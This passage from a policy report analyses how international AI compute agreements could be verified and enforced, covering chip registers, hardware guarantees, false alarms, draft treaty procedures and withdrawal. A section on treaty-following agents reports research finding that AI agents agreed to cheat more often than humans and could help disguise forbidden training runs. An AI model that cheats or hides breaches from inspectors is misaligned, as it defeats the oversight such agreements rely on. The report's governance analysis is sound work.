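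2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. A data centre that both A and B trust repeats those stretches, starting from the saved copies.
4. If each stretch ends close to the next saved copy, this supports B's description of the run. If it doesn't, B has to explain the difference.
5. Only the result leaves the building, so A never sees the model.

A match would be good evidence for a tribunal, because it comes from a test whose rules both sides accepted. But inspectors would need further tests to confirm that the records describe work B really did. They would also need the trusted data centre, which each side would have to secure against the other. And the method covers only the runs B declares, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of its chip time.

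### Checks built into the hardware

A chip could also keep a signed record of its own work. Recent chips include "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of technology for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and with OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. The companies in such a test cooperate, however, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect the technology to withstand everything a hostile state could do.

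It would take years for better chips to replace the existing ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A cheaper idea is to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a box that shows or resists tampering. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Every party would have to be convinced that nobody had hidden a weakness in the processor or the box.

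### Interviews and whistleblowers

The people who build AI models can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for Gemini. A forbidden project would be hard to keep secret if that many people knew about it. But a government could use a much smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of people it needs.

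Inspectors could interview staff on a narrow list of questions, preferably in a neutral country. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to report, and perhaps asylum. American legislators are also considering financial rewards. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that still needed the House's approval would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

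Testimony is easier to present than an intercepted message, but judges would have to decide whether the witness is reliable, and the witness may have family in B. Testimony is most useful when it tells inspectors where to look. If a technician says that one hall of a data centre ran an undeclared project, inspectors can check that claim against the power readings and the register.

### How ready the methods are

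The estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart. "High" feasibility means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that some invention is needed, probably less than what 200 experts could achieve in a year.

| Method | What it could show | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction of a possible data centre | High | Less than 1 year |
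| Register of chips | Who owns the chips and where they should be | High | Less than 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the register is right | High | Less than 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances | Whether chips come or go between visits | High | Less than 2 years |
| Timed messages to chips | Roughly where a chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips could not take part in a large run | High | Less than 1 year |
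| Known patterns of power and network use | Whether the chips have switched to other work | High | Less than 2 years |
| Re-running part of a declared run | Whether B described the run correctly | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | What a chip computed, or that it followed the rules | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any breach that employees know about | High | Less than 1 year |

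Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They assume that governments worldwide act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions "very optimistic". They also count from the start of a serious effort, so a method they estimated in 2024 would take two years may not be ready now.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable even if states needed them very soon. They seem to differ mainly over politics. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to make up for missing technology if governments let them in. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and look for methods those users could accept. Given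 how the United States and China treat their most advanced models, Harack and colleagues' assumption looks more realistic.

The reports also differ on how many data centres inspectors would have to cover. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, which would bring small data centres into the system. The number of data centres covered would affect the cost of an agreement and how many governments would have to join.

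Experts agree even less about hardware. The views of those the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted ranged from one estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Where these reports agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people worked on several of them. Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage also worked on Baker and colleagues' paper. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the discussion behind the UN brief. The reports are also mostly analyses of designs, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

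### How false alarms discourage complaints

Some alarms will have innocent causes. For example, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an honest developer's chips may perform 50% more operations than it declared. If A complains about such a case, it loses time and credibility, and B may become less willing to cooperate.

Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 checks a year, and there is a real breach behind 20 of them. The method catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the cases in which nothing is wrong. It therefore produces 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Now suppose A gains 50 from a justified complaint and loses 20 from a mistaken one. A second, independent check with the same accuracy changes A's decision:

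| Evidence before A complains | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct | A's average result per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 16 | 49 | 25% | Loses about 3 |
| Two checks that agree | About 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% | Gains about 39 |

With one check, A is better off ignoring every alarm, even though the method catches most breaches, so B would have little to fear from it. With two checks, A should complain whenever both raise an alarm, though about three more breaches then go unnoticed. The benefit depends on the checks being independent, because two calculations based on the same faulty power meter would usually be wrong at the same time.

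The problem gets worse as compliance improves. If there were only 2 breaches in 1,000 checks, the single method would still produce about 50 false alarms, and only 3% of its alarms would be correct. A might get used to dismissing alarms, and B could eventually take advantage of that. An unused procedure may therefore become weaker simply because there have been few breaches to find.

A low-risk first step would help. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the chips in question. A can ask for clarification without accusing anyone, so being wrong would do it little harm. If B's answer is convincing, the matter ends; otherwise A has a better case.

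### What the methods would still miss

Governments would start with an incomplete register, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any central record. For some years, a chip found in the wrong place might indicate a breach or just a gap in the register. Inspectors would also struggle to rule out small amounts of undeclared computing, since every measurement has a margin of error.

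Those small amounts become more important as AI progresses, because developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and chips become faster and more common. Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably cannot indefinitely prevent anyone from reaching a given level of ability. The agreement could allow monitoring of the most advanced models and give other states time to prepare for them. The parties would have to revise the limit regularly, and a complaint might fail because the dangerous model was legal under an outdated limit.

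### Checking who uses a model

An agreement may also limit who can use a finished model. Counting chips is much less useful here, because running a model for a few people takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues think that power meters, interviews and whistleblowers probably wouldn't catch such small-scale use reliably. Checks inside the chips or on the data passing between them might catch it, once the technology is ready.

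Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors would need to know where every copy of the model is running and whether each copy has the agreed controls. The most promising approach is to keep the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it, inside one or a few closely guarded data centres. Inspectors could then watch for copies leaving and check how the model handles requests. If a copy did leave, they would have to search for it on all the other computers in the world.

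Inspectors could know everything about the copies and still not know who is using them. A data centre can record that an account in Singapore sent a request, but the account holder may be working for a company elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need to audit customer records, much as banking regulators check whether banks know their clients. The evidence would largely be contracts, payments and identity documents, which courts already know how to handle. Users' privacy would limit how much inspectors could see.

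A promise to provide access raises the opposite problem. Suppose B has promised C the use of its best model. C would know at once if B cut it off, but would find it harder to prove that B had quietly supplied a weaker model. Secure hardware could check that the model answering C's requests is the one C tested by comparing their digital fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this technology is one to four years away. Until then, C could repeat its earlier tests and look for a drop in performance. Neither method would show whether B was keeping a better model for itself. To check that, inspectors would need access to all of B's leading models.

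## Enforcement designs proposed for AI agreements

Good evidence helps A only if someone has the power to act on it. No agreement on compute yet gives anyone that power, so most of the designs are still only proposals.

One of the most detailed designs is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It disclaims expertise in international law and is offered as an illustration. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*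 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China much more control. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Both versions contain the same main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (basic calculations), or train an existing model further with more than 10²³. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the higher figure.
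- States have to report a training run in advance if it will use more than 10²² operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored building.

### A complaint under the web draft

Suppose A, B and C have joined the treaty in the web draft, and A suspects B of exceeding the limit. A new agency runs the treaty, with a technical secretariat and a council of 15 states. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten. A's complaint would go as follows:

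1. A tells B, the Council and the head of the secretariat what it suspects. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy A, it can ask the Council to examine the matter and to order a challenge inspection, which needs a majority vote.
3. B has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
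4. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring or restrictions, make B give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that other states take "protective actions".

If the Council voted within a day, inspectors could be at the site about a week after A's first message. A WTO complainant might still be in consultations seven weeks later.

Some features of the web draft would make a complaint more likely to start and to succeed. The Council can order an inspection based on the secretariat's own analysis, even if no state has asked for one, which raises c in the deterrence calculation. The draft also treats every unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so A doesn't have to prove what B intended, which raises r, the chance of an adverse finding.

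The procedure also has several gaps:

- The Council has no clear deadline for deciding on a complaint. The draft tells it to vote if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, but this rule appears in a passage about changes to technical rules.
- Ten members have to be present for a vote, so six could prevent one by staying away.
- Both A and B have to approve the inspectors. The agency keeps lists of approved people, but there is no default rule for what happens if B rejects them all.
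- Nothing stops an accused state that sits on the Council from voting on its own case.
- The listed remedies do not include deleting the finished model, which may be what B most wants to keep.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but both versions of their proposal require a vote to start an inspection, whereas the convention lets one proceed unless a vote stops it. Under the convention's rule, it would take 12 of the 15 votes to stop an inspection. The web draft requires eight votes to start one, so every abstention helps the state facing inspection.

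### A council of two

Scher and colleagues' version has the same deadlines, but the Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it is in breach. For these two states, r is effectively zero, and so is the expected loss from any penalty that depends on a finding.

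Scher and colleagues argue that the Council should reflect which countries lead in AI, and that it can react faster if few states have to agree. They expect the two powers to check on each other mainly through their own intelligence services, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass all its information to both. These arrangements raise d, the chance of detection, but leave each power to decide how to respond to a breach by the other.

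C would have much less protection than in the web draft, where it could hope to win over a majority of the Council or be elected to it. In this version it can still raise a concern, but no action follows unless the United States and China agree. The two powers would probably find this version easier to sign, since the United States has firmly refused to let WTO panels judge its security measures. But the complaints procedure is weakest against the states most able to exceed the limit.

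### What happens if nobody answers

The two versions have opposite default rules for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Under the web draft, a run that a state reports is approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, although the state can appeal excessive delays. A run is therefore approved by default only if the agency is too overstretched to give notice or forgets to.

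Under Scher and colleagues' version, a run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors are both at the data centre and have approved it in writing. An understaffed office therefore could not let a dangerous run through by accident, but either power could hold up an ordinary research project in C by not sending an inspector.

The web draft has stricter defaults elsewhere. If the agency cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, their owner has to switch them off. A factory has to stop making AI chips if the agency cannot track them. The agency can also pause a reported run that shows worrying behaviour without waiting for a complaint. These rules would probably constrain B more than the dispute article does, because they apply even if no rival is willing to accuse it.

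### Action by a single state

Article XII, which is nearly the same in both versions, lets a state act alone if it has credible evidence that another state or group is breaking, or is about to break, the main limits in order to develop superintelligence. The state may take protective actions that are "necessary and proportionate", including military force as a last resort. It has to explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

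The dispute article does little to restrain protective actions. Under Article I, the parties accept the dispute procedure to minimise unnecessary protective actions, but Article XII does not require a state to use it first. The steps that Article XII says should normally come first include sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but not a complaint under the treaty. A state can skip all of these steps in an emergency, and it decides for itself whether there is one. Nobody else has to find its evidence credible before it acts.

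Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Article XII therefore works much like a self-judging clause until the action is over. The later review is stricter in one respect than the WTO panel's reading of Article XXI, because the Council may decide that an action was unnecessary, whereas the panel left that judgement to the government. Unlike a tariff, however, an attack cannot be reversed after a government loses its case. In the two-member version, the Council could not even criticise the United States or China without that country's agreement.

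Scher and colleagues defend putting the power in writing because they think that states are more likely to comply if they know the possible consequences of a breach, and that a written rule can also limit the response. In the deterrence calculation, Article XII raises both e and L because a severe penalty can be imposed before a finding.

The main objection to using force is that a state may attack by mistake. In the earlier example of false alarms, a state that acted on a single check would be wrong three times out of four. If B fears an attack even when it complies, it has less reason to comply and more reason to hide its chips. Force can also make later verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since then.

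The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments do not accept that it covers a danger that is still developing. Article XII also applies to states that never agreed to the treaty.

A safer text would require the accuser to request an inspection first, and would let the accuser act only if B refused entry or the Council missed a fixed deadline. This would delay the accuser by about a week. A powerful state might ignore the rule, but it would then be in breach itself.

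### How quickly B could finish

Whether a week is fast enough depends on how many chips B uses. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The other figures below follow from theirs, assuming larger groups of chips work just as efficiently.

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations, where reporting starts | 7 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
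| 10²⁴ operations, the limit | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit | 200 years | 3 years | 4 months |

With 10,000 chips, B could pass the limit before its 36 hours to acknowledge A's message ran out. If B went to 100 times the limit, the run would last about four months, like the one in the compute example, and inspectors could arrive with most of it still to come. An urgent order like the one in the *Arctic Sunrise* case, which took about a month, would also come in time to interrupt that run, but not a 12-day run on 1,000 chips. A WTO-style ruling after a year would be too late for both.

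The complaints procedure is therefore most useful against large breaches, which are also the most dangerous as long as better models need more compute. For small, fast breaches, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors who are already on site or on controls built into the chips.

### Making trade and chips depend on a certificate

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and others, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions and making trade and access to chips conditional on the certificate. A country that did not control its AI developers properly would lose the certificate, and with it some of its trade and access to chips.

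This would mainly raise e and L, because customs and licensing officials in many countries could apply the penalty as part of their normal work. If the certifying body carried out regular audits, enforcement would also depend less on A's willingness to accuse B.

The penalty would hurt a country like Malaysia, which depends on American chips and the American market, much more than the United States. A government with enough influence over the certifying body could also use certificates to protect its own industries. A WTO member that refused imports from an uncertified country might have to defend itself in a WTO case, perhaps by invoking Article XXI.

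Certifying a whole country's oversight of AI is still only a proposal, but parts of the idea already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national AI policies, considers whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international arrangement for recognising certificates. The United States does something similar on its own when it considers a country's export controls in deciding on chip licences.

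MIRI's draft uses membership similarly. Members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but the agency would normally refuse sales to outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a related idea, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which he describes as a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

In September 2026 the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" urged the creation of a verification body. Such a body would mainly raise d, but it would also raise c if its staff could open cases on their own authority. States could still weaken it by refusing it access or money.

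### Chips that need other states' permission

Engineers could also build enforcement into the chips. In one design that Scher and colleagues discuss, new AI chips would work only while several states kept renewing their licences. If B left the agreement, the others could stop renewing the licences for its chips. As with the Iran snapback, B would lose something by default unless other states agreed that it should keep it. But no customs officer or sanctions committee would have to carry out the penalty afterwards, so e could be close to 1.

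If B started cheating just after its licences were renewed for 30 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 25 times the permitted number of operations before the chips stopped. Daily renewal would prevent almost all of this computation, but a technical fault or a cyberattack on the renewal system could then shut down every data centre that depended on it.

The power to refuse is also easy to abuse. A might withhold its approval over a tariff dispute, and hospitals and banks in B could lose services that run on those chips. B would then need a fast complaints procedure. The drafters could reduce this danger by letting a licence lapse only if several states refused to renew it.

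The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), the sealed secure processor described earlier, could also enforce rules on what a chip may do. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a chip could block the training of a model above a compute limit unless the model passed safety checks. The device would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed them.

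A working FlexHEG could stop a breach without a complaint. In the deterrence calculation, it lowers G because B has to spend time and money defeating the device, and it raises d if the device shows signs of tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests that a mature system could let states leave most AI computing uninspected.

If eight out of ten states have to sign a change to the rules, any three can block it, and any eight can impose it on the other two. Requiring unanimity would protect every state from unwanted changes, but a single state could then block a lower compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, if one state blocked a lower limit for two years, developers could legally train models that would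 have taken nine times the permitted compute at the start of that period.

Some rules are also hard to enforce through chips. A chip can count operations, but it may be unable to detect when someone uses a model maliciously. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that early versions will compromise on security and support only simpler rules. As of 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress towards on-chip controls that could resist a capable state trying to cheat secretly.

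### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for work that a treaty covers. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states build these agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If officials told such an agent to split a forbidden training run among several data centres and disguise the records, it would refuse.

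The proposal responds to a weakness in verification, which depends partly on people objecting to what they are told to do. Officials and engineers may refuse, leak documents or worry about being prosecuted later. An AI agent loyal only to its government does none of these things. The article cites research in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and AI agents agreed to cheat far more often than humans did. Ordinary AI agents could therefore make breaches easier to carry out and harder to detect.

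Treaty-following agents would lower G by making B do the forbidden work another way. They might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections. But B's officials could do the work themselves or use another agent, so A would still need to know which agents B was running. Whoever trained the agent could also teach it a convenient reading of the treaty.

The agent also needs a text it can apply. It could check a training run against a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but would struggle to decide what counts as a "meaningful" military advantage under the San Francisco Declaration. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special rules of interpretation and tribunals for treaties that AI agents would follow. A dispute-settlement clause might then be useful even if nobody had broken the treaty, since a ruling on a disputed phrase could guide every party's agents. The article presents all this as conditional on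 solving technical, legal and political problems.

| Design | Effect on the deterrence calculation | Who could block or abuse it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a 15-member council | Raises c and r | A majority friendly to the accused, or six absent members | Proposed |
| Complaint to a US–China council | Raises d for both powers, but r is effectively zero against either | The United States or China alone | Proposed |
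| Action by a single state | Raises e and L | A state that exaggerates its evidence | Proposed as a treaty right |
| Certification | Raises e and L | The largest markets and chip suppliers | Proposed, though the US uses similar criteria in licensing |
| Verification body | Raises d, and perhaps c | States that refuse access or money | Proposed |
| Chip licences that expire | Raises e | Any state whose approval is needed | Proposed |
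| FlexHEG | Lowers G and may raise d | Enough states to block or impose new rules | Proposed, with technology still to be developed |
| Treaty-following agents | Lowers G | The state that trains or replaces the agents | Proposed |

### Leaving the agreement

B may also try to escape enforcement by withdrawing. Both versions of MIRI's draft let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk, a common formula in arms control. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other states can still use Article XII against it after it leaves.

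Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that leaves an agreement because it thinks its survival is at stake seems unlikely to give up its chips first.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. If a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them, he argues, members should be free to respond before it catches up. According to Epoch AI figures he cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th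 percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed.

The two proposals protect against different dangers. Finke worries that members will be stuck in the agreement while an outsider overtakes them, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. MIRI's draft focuses more on the danger from a state that leaves. If B gave notice, waited until its withdrawal took effect, and then trained a model for four months on chips it had managed to keep, the others would have eight months from B's notice to respond under Finke's terms and 16 under the draft's.

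Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, and that states comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. If chip licences expired when B left the agreement, the length of the notice period would matter much less, because B could no longer use its existing chips.

The proposals also differ in how long the agreement lasts by default. The agreement in MIRI's draft would continue indefinitely. Finke's would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it for another two years. A state that wanted the limits in Finke's agreement to end could therefore wait and refuse consent, without having to give notice or claim an emergency.

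A state remains bound during the notice period, so B could not avoid an inspection by giving notice when A complains. Inspectors would be due in about a week, so even a four-month notice period is long enough. If rulings took as long as they do at the WTO, B could leave before the ruling, unless the agreement kept a state bound until any complaint against it was over. Similarly, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does not let a state involved in an armed conflict leave until the conflict ends.
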